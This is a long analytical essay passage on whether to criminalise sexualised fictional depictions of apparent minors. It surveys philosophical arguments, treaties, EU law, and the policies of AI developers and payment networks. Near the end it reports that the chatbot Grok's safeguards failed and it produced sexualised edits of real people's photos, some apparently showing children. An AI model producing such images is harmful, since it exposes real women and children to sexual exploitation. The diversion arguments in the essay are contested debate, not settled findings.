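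The precautionary argument for a ban is strongest against photorealistic images, which artists rarely need. But it considers only the risk that allowing the material leads to abuse. If some people use the material instead of abusing children, a ban would also lead to abuse, and those victims count equally. During Denmark's debate over banning childlike dolls, experts warned for this reason that a ban without solid evidence might itself be risky.

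Suppose lawmakers think a ban is equally likely to prevent 20 offences and to cause 20. Its expected effect on children is then zero, but it would certainly take up police time and send people to prison who have hurt nobody. Precaution supports the ban only if there is some further reason to think incitement is more likely than diversion, or would have a larger effect. Supporters can cite the gateway accounts and the studies of real abuse images, while opponents can cite the low rates of offending among people who view only fiction. Neither body of evidence is strong, but for drawings the opponents' evidence at least concerns the relevant kind of material.

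Critics also object to requiring proof of harmlessness in criminal law. Regulators often keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, but the maker loses only sales. Here the state would imprison people because nobody had proved that their drawings have no harmful effects. Few pastimes could pass that test. Alcohol contributes to violence, including violence against children, yet no country that allows its sale requires drinkers to prove that it doesn't.

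A supporter of the ban can reply that alcohol gives pleasure to billions of people and that these images do not. That is a fair point about what a ban would take away, but the case for banning the images would then rest on the judgement that they are worth so little that a suspicion of danger is enough, rather than on evidence that they are dangerous.

A burden of proof is also unfair if nobody can lawfully meet it. Where possessing the images is a crime, researchers cannot easily show them to volunteers, and users who answer questions honestly may be confessing to an offence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that some carefully controlled form of synthetic material, made without real children, might help certain people avoid offending, and that researchers could study it under strict conditions. A legislature that bans the images as a precaution could exempt approved research, as Australia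 does. It could also fund long-term studies of people in treatment and set a date to review the results.

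## Harm in the content itself: the philosophical arguments

Suppose long-term studies showed that sexualized fictional images of apparent minors neither lead anyone to abuse a child nor keep anyone from doing so. Many people would still think something is wrong with the images, but it is hard to say what. The most familiar objection to child sexual abuse material, that someone abused a child to make it, does not apply to fictional images.

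*Virtual child pornography and utilitarianism* (2004) sets out the options for a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being. A utilitarian can give up the belief that fictional images are wrong, give up utilitarianism, or try to reconcile the two. One way to reconcile them is to look for less direct effects, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues do when they reject the idea that AI-generated images are victimless. Other writers have looked for a wrong that would remain without those effects.

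### Bad, wrong and punishable

An argument about these images may show that an image is bad, that a person does wrong by making or enjoying it, or that the state may punish that person. People often treat an argument for one of these conclusions as an argument for another, although each can be true without the others.

If a man buys a catalogue of children's clothes because the photographs arouse him, his use of the photographs is wrong, but the photographs themselves are not bad. An object can also be bad without everyone who handles it doing wrong. In *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography*, a 2010 article on the British ban on drawn images, Ost reports that the British Board of Film Classification was worried about ancient Greek and Roman pottery. Some of it shows sexual scenes with figures who look like children, and the potters may have meant it to arouse. Even if such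 a pot was a bad thing to make, a curator who looks after it does nothing wrong. Some wrongs also seem unsuited to criminal punishment. Someone who tells a racist joke to a friend at home does wrong, but few people would want the police to arrest him for it.

### The gamer's dilemma

Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, started from a common defence of violent video games, that murdering a character is harmless because nobody really dies. But nobody is really abused when a player makes his character abuse a fictional child, and most people think this would be wrong. Players must therefore find a moral difference between the two acts, condemn many popular games, or accept games that simulate child abuse.

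Luck considered several possible differences and found none convincing. One was that children deserve special protection, but Montefiore and Formosa (2022) point out in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* that some well-known games let players kill child characters. Real-world effects do not yet provide an answer either. Montefiore and Formosa cite reviews that link violent games to small increases in aggression, but found no comparable research on games that simulate child abuse.

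The same puzzle applies to drawings. Crime comics show murders in detail to entertain readers, and few people think worse of those who enjoy them. Since a reader only looks at what a player would choose to do, a drawing should, if anything, be easier to excuse than a game.

### Bartel's answer

In 2012, the philosopher Christopher Bartel proposed a solution to the gamer's dilemma. He argued that a game depicting the sexual abuse of a child is itself child pornography, which is wrong to consume, whereas a game depicting a murder is not itself a murder. On this view, a player who simulates abuse does something wrong in the real world, while a player who simulates murder does not. *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a commentary published by the technology ethics institute IEET, notes that Bartel claimed only that the dilemma "may" fail.

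Patridge (2013), in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games*, objects to the claim that every such game is pornography. She uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which something is pornography only if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it for sexual arousal. Rea notes that the Sears catalogue was not pornography, even though, according to an old joke, generations of American boys used it that way. A game that its makers designed to shock and its players find grotesquely funny would not meet the definition either. This objection matters less for the drawings that most of the laws target, because many of the artists intended to arouse their audience.

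*Virtual Paedophilia as Child Pornography, and Harm Done to Women*, a chapter on Bartel's argument, raises the more serious objection that ordinary child pornography is so wrong because it involves the abuse of a child, which a fictional image does not. Calling both "child pornography" does not show that they are wrong for the same reason. The name is also open to dispute. Benn (2019) argues in *Child Pornography in the Digital Age* that digital technology forces us to reconsider what an image is, what makes it an image of a child, and what makes it sexual. However, Bartel takes his reason for condemning fictional images from an earlier paper by Neil Levy, so he does not rely on the name alone.

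### Levy on images that make inequality attractive

Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, reviewed the evidence that fictional images harm children and found it inconclusive. He argued that the images harm women instead. As Patridge reconstructs it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Women do not have equal standing with men, partly because people treat them as existing for men's sexual pleasure.
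2. Images that make inequality sexually attractive reinforce this treatment.
3. Sex between an adult and a child is always unequal, so an image that presents it as arousing makes inequality attractive.
4. Such images therefore contribute to the subordination of women, even when no woman appears in them.

Patridge thinks Levy may well be right, but she objects that this is the wrong kind of reason. People who recoil from a picture of an adult abusing a child are thinking about the child, while Levy's explanation is about women. It also implies that the picture would become acceptable, on this ground at least, once women achieved equality. The argument also applies to much ordinary advertising, which Patridge suspects does more damage because it is everywhere and people accept it.

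In partial reply, Montefiore and Formosa suggest that people may object to simulated sexual violence in general, whatever the victim's age. Popular games sometimes let players kill children, but very few let them sexually assault an adult. If that is the real objection, it covers women as directly as children. Sexual assault is also far more common than murder, and many people hold prejudices that excuse it. Australian police recorded 396 victims of homicide in 2020, about two thirds of them male, and 27,505 victims of sexual assault, 84% of them female. In one survey, 42% of Australians agreed that women commonly use accusations of sexual assault to get back at men. A game that treats sexual assault as entertainment might strengthen such attitudes, but few people hold attitudes excusing murder that a game could strengthen.

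Montefiore and Formosa admit that nobody has measured this effect. That is also a problem for Levy, because "contributes to" is a causal claim. He has replaced an unproven effect on children with an unproven effect on women, and his argument would fail if the studies imagined at the start had also found no effect on women's standing.

### Whether the images degrade all children

It seems more natural to say that the images wrong children. Three Canadian judges took this view in *Sharpe*, where they thought that such pictures degrade all children, and the Swedish Supreme Court accepted a weaker version for lifelike images.

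Patridge doubts that the comparison with women works. She argues that degrading pictures of women do harm because they fit a wider pattern in which society accepts the sexual use of women. Society condemns the sexual use of children, so a picture that sexualises them goes against the accepted view rather than reinforcing it. She does not deny that many children suffer abuse, only that society oppresses children as a group by sexualising them.

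Montefiore and Formosa reply that the taboo is weaker than it seems. The media sexualise teenage celebrities, and a popular kind of pornography makes adult women look younger than they are. Abuse is also common: an estimated 1.4 million Australian adults experienced it before the age of 15. But their examples from popular culture mostly concern teenagers, as they acknowledge in a note. The reply is therefore stronger for pictures of 17-year-olds than for pictures of small children, which people usually find much worse.

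A defender of the argument could drop the claim about social patterns and say that a degrading picture is an insult even if it changes nobody's standing. That is plausible, but it shows only that the picture is bad. A ban could also have a degrading effect. Ost quotes Amy Adler, an American legal scholar, who argues that child pornography law makes people search pictures of children for sexual meanings and so adopt an abuser's point of view. This is a concern for pictures of children who are merely undressed, but not for explicit drawings, because their sexual meaning is obvious.

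### Meanings that a viewer cannot set aside

Patridge (2011), in *The Incorrigible Social Meaning of Video Game Imagery*, gives her own account, which does not depend on harm. Her example is a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. American racists have long used such pictures to mock and dehumanise Black people. A cartoonist who drew one as a compliment would still have drawn a racist insult, because that history fixes what the picture means in the United States. Patridge calls such a meaning "incorrigible" because it is extremely hard to overturn. The same cartoon might not have that meaning in a country without this history.

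Applied to sexual images of children, the argument has these steps:

1. Some fictional images refer to a real injustice against a real group, whatever their makers intend.
2. Anyone who understands this and cares about the victims will not treat the image as mere make-believe.
3. A sexual image of a child refers to real abuse, in which adults target children because they are children.
4. Someone who enjoys the image therefore lacks proper sensitivity towards real victims, even if they would never hurt anyone.

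This gives Patridge an answer to Luck. In an ordinary shooting game, the player kills aliens, spies or enemy soldiers, and the killing has little connection with any real injustice. Her 2013 paper contrasts this with a game in which players hunt down and lynch Black characters. Most people would find that game appalling, even though the simulated act is still murder. On her account, the important factor is how closely the fiction reflects a real wrong, which explains our reactions to both games better than a simple contrast between murder and sexual abuse does.

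However, meanings depend on communities. If watermelon can mean different things in different countries, manga fans in Tokyo might say that in their tradition a drawn girl does not refer to real girls at all. Patridge replies that sexual images of young children may be an exception, because just about anyone who enjoys the thought of sex with young children has a character flaw, wherever they live. But here she assumes much of what she needs to prove. She can point to a history that explains why the watermelon image is insulting, but her reply about sexual images relies on a judgement of the viewer that the fans would say does not describe them.

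Patridge acknowledges that her case is easier to make for racist jokes, and that she has not shown that everyone must see a simulation of child abuse as a reflection of reality. But she has a good argument that people may reasonably refuse to enjoy such images and think less of those who do.

### The viewer's character and desires

Other philosophers focus on the viewer. Matt McCormick argued in 2001 that people who simulate terrible acts train themselves in vice. Patridge thinks this prediction about effects misses what bothers us. If a friend cheerfully told us she had just enjoyed simulating the abuse of a child, we would mainly think she was already a worse person than we had believed, rather than worry that she might become worse.

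Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, thinks we can criticise someone for enjoying fictional cruelty just as we can for enjoying real cruelty, because our reactions to imaginary events are real. As a general rule, this argument condemns too much. Patridge points out that people who enjoy a game about running a mafia family usually have no sympathy for organised crime.

Another philosopher, Garry Young, distinguishes idle fantasies from surrogate ones. Someone with an idle fantasy enjoys imagining an act without wanting to do it. Someone with a surrogate fantasy enjoys it because it partly satisfies a real desire for the act. Most people who play shooting games want to win or to compete, and killing is how they score points. A person who uses a sexual picture for its intended purpose is really aroused by what it depicts. This difference probably best explains why we react differently to violent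 games and sexual pictures, but it doesn't prove what any particular viewer wants. People can enjoy fantasies that they would hate to see come true, and some manga fans say it is the drawn style that attracts them.

Moen and Sterri (2018), in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, defend people who are sexually attracted to children but never act on it. They respond to John Danaher, who argued that people who have sex with childlike robots either want to commit real abuse or lack an important moral sensitivity. Moen and Sterri grant for the sake of argument that this may be true of most people. But someone attracted to children did not choose the attraction and cannot redirect it at will. They argue that if that person stays away from children and uses fictional images instead, the decision shows concern for children. They add that the attraction need not include any wish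 to do harm.

Abstaining from abuse deserves moral credit, but the credit belongs to the decision not to abuse a child, which people can make without using the images. The absence of ill will doesn't settle much either, since sexual contact wrongs a child whatever the adult feels. In a note, Patridge considers the hardest case, someone who could avoid abusing a child only by using fictional images. She thinks that person ought to use them, but that the need would still reveal a serious flaw. Whether anyone is in that position depends on the unproven claim that the images divert people from abuse.

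An argument from character also fits badly with a criminal statute, because it may lead to quite different judgments of a curious student, a collector of strange comics and a man who wants to abuse a child, even if all three own the same picture.

### Attempts to dissolve the dilemma

Some philosophers deny that there is a difference to explain. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* defends the view that virtual murder is wrong too. This view is consistent, but it condemns a pastime that millions of people consider innocent.

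Others argue that our reactions depend on context. El Ali's *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* argues that Luck's puzzle ignores how games present the acts in them. In a game that tells a fixed story, the player has little choice, and either act may be permissible as part of the story. In a simulation that lets players do whatever they like, choosing either act may be wrong. Erick Ramirez focuses on realism instead, and argues that a simulated act matters morally when performing it feels close to performing the real one.

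Montefiore and Formosa agree that context can reverse our reactions. If a game showed a slow, sadistic murder in detail but only implied an act of abuse and moved straight on, they expect that many players would object more to the murder. To test whether context fully explains our reactions, they imagine a game with ten levels and two versions, one about murder and one about child abuse. With each level, both versions become more realistic at the same rate and give the player more control. Both seem acceptable at the lowest levels, which resemble reading *The Godfather* or *Lolita*, and intolerable at the highest. But in the middle, perhaps from level four to level six, they think most players would accept the murder version and reject the other.

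They suspect that this remaining difference has little to do with morality. Shooting has been a normal part of video games since *Space Invaders* in 1978, and players are so used to killing enemies that they hardly notice when a victim is innocent. Sexual abuse has no such tradition in games, so our discomfort with it may be closer to a matter of taste, like an unwillingness to eat insects. Luck gives a moral explanation instead, arguing in a 2022 paper that some wrongs are so grave that people should not treat them lightly even in fiction, and that child abuse is one of them while murder, in many games, is not.

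Convention explains why players tolerate so much killing. It explains their objection to child abuse less convincingly, since designers may have avoided the subject because they thought it wrong to make a game of it. Nobody has yet tested the ten-level game on real players, so the middle levels rest on a guess about what people would say.

Montefiore and Formosa's conclusion also applies less to pornography than it first appears to. They accept that there may well be a genuine moral difference when a game is unambiguously pornographic and deliberately encourages fantasies of real abuse. The puzzle remains mainly for fiction that deals with abuse without being pornographic.

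### What harm and offence can justify

Under Mill's harm principle, even if enjoying these images is wrong, the state may punish it only if it harms someone else. Ost applies the principle to the British offence and finds harm easy to show when a drawing records real abuse or shows a recognisable child. But she writes that no version of the principle has yet covered harm to imaginary beings.

Ost accepts a broader idea of harm. She thinks images that treat children as sexual objects promote a harmful attitude, and that this can justify punishing the people who create and distribute them. She does not think it justifies punishing possession, because an owner who shows the images to nobody does not promote that attitude. The same reasoning applies to an artist who keeps a drawing private, so her argument supports a ban on distribution better than a ban on all creation. As an alternative, she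 suggests keeping the possession offence but acquitting anyone who proves that the image is wholly invented.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted a second reason for criminal law: preventing serious offence to other people. He asked lawmakers to weigh how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. A sexual picture of a child on a billboard would clearly fail this test. A picture in a locked drawer offends people only because they know, or suspect, that such pictures exist. Feinberg called this the problem of "bare knowledge". He accepted that the feeling may be profound, but thought the people who feel it are not normally wronged, because they are outraged on behalf of their principles and nobody has violated their rights.

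He made an exception for private conduct that insults a group the offended person belongs to, such as racist mockery at a closed meeting. Ost mentions that people who were abused as children might have a similar claim, but she does not think this explains most people's disgust. Levy's argument could extend the exception much further, since he believes the images work against all women. The exception would still be a weak basis for prison, because almost any private insult to a large group could then become a crime.

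### Hart, Devlin and the enforcement of morals

The alternative is to punish immorality as such. The classic debate about this began in 1957, when a government committee recommended that Britain stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, disagreed with the committee's reasoning. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may use the law to defend its morality just as it defends itself against treason. He would judge what that morality forbids by what an ordinary juror regards with real disgust and indignation. H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied that Devlin had no evidence that private immorality makes societies collapse, and that a society's moral views can change without destroying it. He also denied that anyone who values individual liberty could recognise a right to be free from distress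 at what others do in private.

A supporter of the ban on drawings can fairly say that disgust at child abuse is a response to a terrible wrong, whereas the disgust people once felt towards gay couples was a prejudice. But that shows only that people are right to be disgusted by abuse. A legal moralist still has to show that owning a drawing of it is seriously immoral, and that punishing this immorality is worth the police searches and prison sentences it requires. Ost notes that the American legal theorist Michael Moore has defended legal moralism from within the liberal tradition, so people who value freedom can hold this position too.

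Ost's main complaint about the British law is that Parliament confused the two kinds of justification. Ministers said the ban would protect children from harm, but the statute's test of offensiveness and disgust is a moral one. The government also cited "the protection of morals" to explain why the ban was compatible with the rights to privacy and free expression. Parliament's human rights committee concluded that ministers had not given strong enough reasons for the offence.

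Al Alosi, an Australian legal scholar, reaches a different conclusion in a chapter on the same theories. Al Alosi argues that offence and legal moralism have problems but support a ban on distributing and possessing fictional images better than the harm principle does. Both scholars find it hard to justify the possession offence by harm alone, but they disagree about whether moral disapproval can supply the missing justification.

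### An artwork that condemns abuse

The comic by the survivor of childhood abuse shows which of these arguments pick out the right images. Four panels clearly depict the abuse, but the book presents it as horrifying. Levy has no reason to object, because the panels do not make inequality attractive. They do not degrade children either, because the artist makes clear throughout the book how much the child mattered. The comic is not pornography under Rea's definition, because the artist did not make it for readers who want to be aroused.

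Patridge's account also gives the right result and explains how the artist achieves it. She says that a racist image usually keeps its meaning unless someone uses it to attack racism. Similarly, the survivor makes the connection between her drawings and real abuse the subject of the book.

A reader might still enjoy the four panels sexually. He would then be doing something wrong with a good book, as with the clothing catalogue. A law based only on what a panel depicts does not distinguish his wrongdoing from her achievement in creating the book.

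A harder case is a painting that shows the scene as the abuser sees it, tender and idealised, and relies on viewers to gradually realise that the view is the abuser's. *Lolita* does something similar in prose. Some viewers will not realise this, and the painting may look just like one that celebrates abuse. Patridge would say that the artist has a duty to work against the obvious meaning. Critics could argue about whether the painting does enough, and that uncertainty is acceptable in criticism but a poor basis for a criminal verdict.

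### A drawing that nobody else sees

A man might draw a sexual picture of an invented child, look at it alone and burn it the next morning, so that nobody else ever learns it existed. Levy's argument barely applies to him, because a picture without an audience does not change how society treats women. It is also hard to see how such a picture lowers the standing of children. The arguments about character and social meaning still apply in full. Patridge's example of someone enjoying a racist joke is a person watching television alone, and she thinks the enjoyment is wrong even then.

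The arguments for punishment are much weaker. The drawing offends nobody, since even Feinberg's problem of bare knowledge requires that people know about it. Devlin argued that private vice can still be society's business, because one man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but a society in which half the population did so would be in trouble. His argument applies only when very many people behave in the same way, and nobody has shown that private drawings are so common or do such damage.

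The state could argue that it is protecting the man from corrupting himself. An English court held in 1972 that obscenity law also protects people who are already partly corrupted from becoming worse. But Ost doubts that putting a scene on paper makes a man worse, since he has already imagined it. Even if it does, a law on this basis would punish him for his own moral good.

The objection from freedom of thought is strongest for private drawings, and it led the Canadian Supreme Court to protect them in *Sharpe*. Unlike a thought, a drawing can be lost, stolen or shown to a child, but that is a weak reason to punish someone for a sketch he burns. A photorealistic picture made with AI is less like a thought, because the software supplies most of the details and because police could end up looking for a child who does not exist if the file leaked.

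*Criminalising fictional child abuse material* (2017), an article on Australian law, makes the same distinction. It accepts a ban on distributing material that glorifies child sexual abuse, even if the children are fictional, but concludes that the risk to real children does not justify punishing people for works they create and keep privately.

The British Parliament considered the same case in February 2009. During the bill's committee stage, Jenny Willott, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions whether she would commit the new offence by scrawling a pornographic image on a piece of paper. He said he expected that she would.

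## Treaties and company rules that cross borders

The rough drawing that would have made Jenny Willott an offender in London would be legal in Osaka. Four treaties narrow such differences by setting a minimum that each member state must include in its criminal law, though a state may always punish more. Three of the four also let a state exclude some or all fictional images. To do so under two of those three, a state must make a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept a particular clause.

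### Four definitions

The oldest of these treaties is the Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which adds to the main UN treaty on children. It defines child pornography as "any representation, by whatever means, of a child" in real or simulated explicit sexual activities, and also covers sexual depictions of a child's body (United Nations, 2000). The definition does not mention fictional children, and the article containing it has no opt-out.

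The definition covers drawn children if a drawing is read broadly as one of the "means". On a narrower reading, "means" refers only to the medium, and the child represented must still be real. The narrower reading fits the protocol better, because its other two subjects, the sale and the prostitution of children, both require a real child.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join. Its definition of child pornography expressly covers invented children by including "realistic images" of a minor. According to the official commentary, these include pictures made entirely by computer. The convention does not require countries to ban ordinary manga drawings, because they are not realistic.

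A state can also refuse the clause on realistic images altogether. Andorra refused both that clause and the one on people who only appear to be minors, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States accepted both clauses only as far as its Constitution allows.

The Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's *Protection of Children against Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse* (2007), has a definition much like the UN protocol's. But it lets states decline to punish the production and possession of material "consisting exclusively of simulated representations or realistic images of a non-existent child". This exception would be unnecessary if the definition did not cover at least some invented children. States that use the exception must still punish distribution. How far "simulated representations" extends to cartoons is less clear.

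The newest treaty is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024. Article 14, in the text reproduced by the Council of the EU, covers visual material that "depicts, describes or represents any person under 18 years of age". A state may limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person", and it does not need a reservation to do so because the article itself allows it.

| Treaty | Invented children | How a state can leave them out |
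|---|---|---|
| Optional Protocol, 2000 | Disputed | No opt-out in the definition |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Covered if the image is realistic | Reservation covering realistic images entirely |
| Lanzarote Convention, 2007 | Covered, though the position of cartoons is unclear | Reservation for making and possessing, not for distributing |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | Covered unless the state chooses otherwise | National law may require an existing person |

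The option in the UN convention angered some campaigners. C-Fam's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens Door to Pedophilia and Legalizes Child Sexting* blames European countries for it and describes many "traditional countries" as unhappy. The title is wrong about the law, because Article 14 limits what a state must punish, and a separate paragraph preserves any stricter duties the state has under other treaties, so Canada's ban is unaffected. But C-Fam has a point about pressure, because a country with a real-child requirement could join without changing its law on drawings and then cite a UN treaty in defence of that law. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, according to NCMEC's *UN General Assembly adopts Convention against Cybercrime*.

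### Pressure to withdraw reservations

The Budapest Convention has 82 members and the Lanzarote Convention has 48, according to a Council of Europe factsheet. In a 2024 declaration, the committee that oversees the Lanzarote Convention suggested that members consider removing their reservations on depictions of children who do not exist (Council of Europe, 2024).

In the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026), the committees for both conventions declared on 2 June 2026 that the existing definitions cover "fully synthetic" material showing a child who does not exist. They encouraged members to review their reservations because AI has made such material more realistic and more plentiful. They also suggested that police give priority to images of real children, and that states respond to children who make such images mainly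 with education or therapy.

Only the state that made a reservation can withdraw it, so the committees cannot cancel one. Their argument from realism also does not apply to cartoons. The Lanzarote Convention allows states to reserve "in whole or in part", so a government persuaded by the argument could accept the duty for photorealistic images and keep its reservation for drawings.

### Japan and the United Nations

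Maud de Boer-Buquicchio, then the UN's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on the sale and sexual exploitation of children, visited Japan in October 2015. FairPlanet reported that at the end of her visit she called for a ban on manga with extreme sexual content involving children, though she accepted that free expression should prevail for adult pornography. In her full report, published the following March (United Nations, 2016), she wrote that international standards treat a pornographic representation of a child as child pornography "regardless of whether the depicted child is real or virtual".

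The Government of Japan (2016) replied within days. It argued that the Optional Protocol does not cover a "virtual child", that Japan had made a reservation to the Budapest Convention's clause on realistic images, and that a special rapporteur's reports express only her own views. It dismissed the Lanzarote Convention as almost the same as the protocol.

The first two answers are sound. The last is weak, because the opt-out in the Lanzarote Convention shows that the drafters thought the convention covered fictional children. But Japan has not joined the convention, so the mistake does not affect Japan's duties.

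The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child is a group of independent experts who monitor compliance with the UN's treaties on children's rights. In its 2019 review of Japan, the committee recommended making it a crime to produce, distribute, possess or view explicit images of children or of "persons predominantly depicted as children".

The committee was also drafting guidelines on the Optional Protocol for all member states. *Japan's Comments on the Draft Guidelines*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that restrictions on expression should be kept to a minimum and that the guidelines would not be binding. The government asked the committee to add the words "as far as it represents an existing child" in several places and to delete a reference to realistic pictures of non-existing children. AFEE, a Japanese free-expression group, also argued that the protocol does not cover fictional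 characters, and accepted an exception only for the rare cartoon that contains photographs of real abuse.

The final guidelines, which the United Nations published later in 2019, do not contain Japan's limiting words. In them, the committee says it is deeply concerned about drawings and virtual images of non-existing children and about their effect on children's dignity. But it only "encourages" states to include such images in their laws, "in particular" when people use them as part of a process of exploiting children. It says "by whatever means" refers to the range of media, online and offline. This wording suggests that the committee wanted states to ban fictional images but did not think the protocol clearly required them to.

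In October 2024 another UN committee, the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), wrote that pornography, video games and "animation products such as manga" could promote violence against women and girls. Its recommendation was milder than the 2019 criticism. The committee asked Japan to apply its existing laws and monitoring programmes effectively, but did not ask for a new offence.

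### When one country needs another's help

Police who want evidence or a suspect from abroad often have to show that the act is a crime in both countries, a condition called double criminality. If Canadian police asked Japan to help prosecute a manga artist, Japan could refuse because she had committed no crime under Japanese law. The 2019 guidelines urge states to drop this condition for the offences in the protocol. Japan had asked the committee to delete that passage, arguing that the condition is a normal part of legal cooperation and that the protocol does not forbid it.

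The Lanzarote Convention requires its members to be able to prosecute their own nationals for producing child pornography abroad, even where local law permits it. A citizen of a member state who makes a realistic image of an invented child while living in Tokyo could therefore face charges at home, unless that state has used the convention's opt-out for producing such images.

### The European Union's directive and the AI Act

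The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish four kinds of material: images of real children in sexual activity, images of their sexual organs, images of people who appear to be children, and "realistic images" of a child. Maximum sentences must be at least one year in prison for possession, two for distribution and three for production. The directive does not require a ban on clearly unrealistic drawings, which helps explain why Sweden and the Netherlands can use a realism test while other members go further.

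A member state may also exempt someone who makes a realistic fictional image and keeps it for private use, provided that they used no real abuse material to make it and there is no risk that it will spread. This is close to the Canadian exception for private drawings. The condition about source material is hard to apply to AI images, because a user rarely knows what pictures the model was trained on.

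The EU is now revising the directive. The European Commission's 2024 proposal would still cover fictional images only if they are realistic. In June 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal (EUbusiness, *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*). The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes new offences involving technology and longer periods for bringing victims' cases to court. According to the IWF (2026), it will also be a crime to design, adapt or supply AI systems for making abuse material. Both sides must still formally adopt the text, and each country must then amend its criminal law.

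The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, dates the amendment's adoption to 8 July and its entry into force to 27 July. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

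According to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban covers systems intended to make abuse material. It also covers general systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Whether the ban covers drawings probably depends on whether courts apply the definition in the 2011 directive, which includes lifelike images of invented children but not obvious cartoons.

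The European Commission's original plan of November 2025 contained no such ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's note, reports that the member states introduced it in March 2026, while Parliament proposed a similar ban on intimate images made without consent. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects that lawmakers rushed the change and bypassed the Act's procedure for adding bans. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are prohibited in the EU.

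### What AI developers forbid

Large AI developers had banned sexual images of minors long before the EU amendment. Their usage policies are contracts, so a developer can refuse a lawful request without showing that the result would hurt anyone. The policies in force at the end of 2025 differed in how clearly they addressed fiction.

Anthropic's policy forbade sexualising minors in fictional settings and role-play, and defined a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law. OpenAI forbade child sexual abuse material whether or not AI had generated any part of it, and its separate rules for model behaviour prohibited all sexual content involving minors. Google banned content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation, but its general policy allowed exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibited sexualising or exploiting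 children but did not mention fiction.

None of these policies exempted users in countries where such drawings are lawful, so the same written rule applied to a user in Tokyo as to one in Toronto. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules resembled a depiction-based ban, while Google's and xAI's left more room for argument about whether they covered cartoons.

One worldwide rule is cheaper for a company to run than separate rules for each country, and it protects the company if users lie about their location. One country's law can therefore influence what people elsewhere may do. For example, a developer that wants customers in Canada has a reason to train its model to refuse such requests everywhere.

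### Platforms, app shops and shared lists

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies its ban on sexualising children to artwork, AI-generated pictures, fictional characters and dolls if they have a human likeness. Apple does not accept pornographic apps in its App Store, whatever the age of the people shown. Google removes apps from its Play store if their makers do not forbid users to share content that exploits children. A Japanese company that wants its comics app in both stores must therefore follow the rules of two American companies, even if all its readers live in Japan.

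Companies also share lists of known abuse images. Software converts each picture into a short code called a hash, and a company compares the codes of its users' files with those on the list. Some hashes still match after someone has resized or slightly altered a picture. The software only finds copies of images that a person has already judged, so what it flags depends on the standard used by the people who compile the list.

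NCMEC and the IWF maintain the best-known lists, which mainly cover images of real abuse. The IWF also offers its members a separate list of web addresses with drawings and other non-photographic images that break British law. If a company in another country chooses to block those addresses, its customers lose access under a British standard that their own country may never have adopted.

In the EU, messaging services can voluntarily scan private messages only under a temporary exception to privacy law. The exception expired on 3 April 2026, and the EU later restored it until 2028, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) permits scanning but does not create a general duty to scan.

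### Card networks

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard write rules for the banks that handle shops' card payments, and the banks pass those rules on to the shops. Mastercard forbids sales that are illegal or could damage its brand. Its examples include images that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value, such as those showing the sexual exploitation of a minor. The wording resembles two parts of the American obscenity test, but the rule applies worldwide and no jury decides whether an image breaks it.

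In recent years, several Japanese shops that sell adult comics have become unable to take Visa or Mastercard payments. Taro Yamada, a member of Japan's upper house who campaigns for free expression, visited Visa's headquarters in 2024. He said he was told there that Visa does not order shops to stop selling lawful works.

In July 2025, two large online game shops removed or hid many adult games after an Australian campaign group lobbied payment companies. Mastercard said it allows all lawful purchases and had not required the restrictions. One of the shops replied that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand.

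Both accounts could be true. A bank that risks a fine for allowing a forbidden sale, but loses only a small fee by refusing a lawful one, has reason to be stricter than the network's rules require. The artist then cannot tell whether to challenge the bank's decision or the network's.

### The dispute over Grok

Grok also answers requests on the social network X. In late December 2025, users found that it would edit photographs posted by other people to make women, and sometimes children, appear undressed or nearly so. xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children, but its safeguards failed to enforce it.

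The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the pictures and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group looked at the finished pictures, not the requests used to make them, so its estimate does not separate altered images of real children from images of invented ones.

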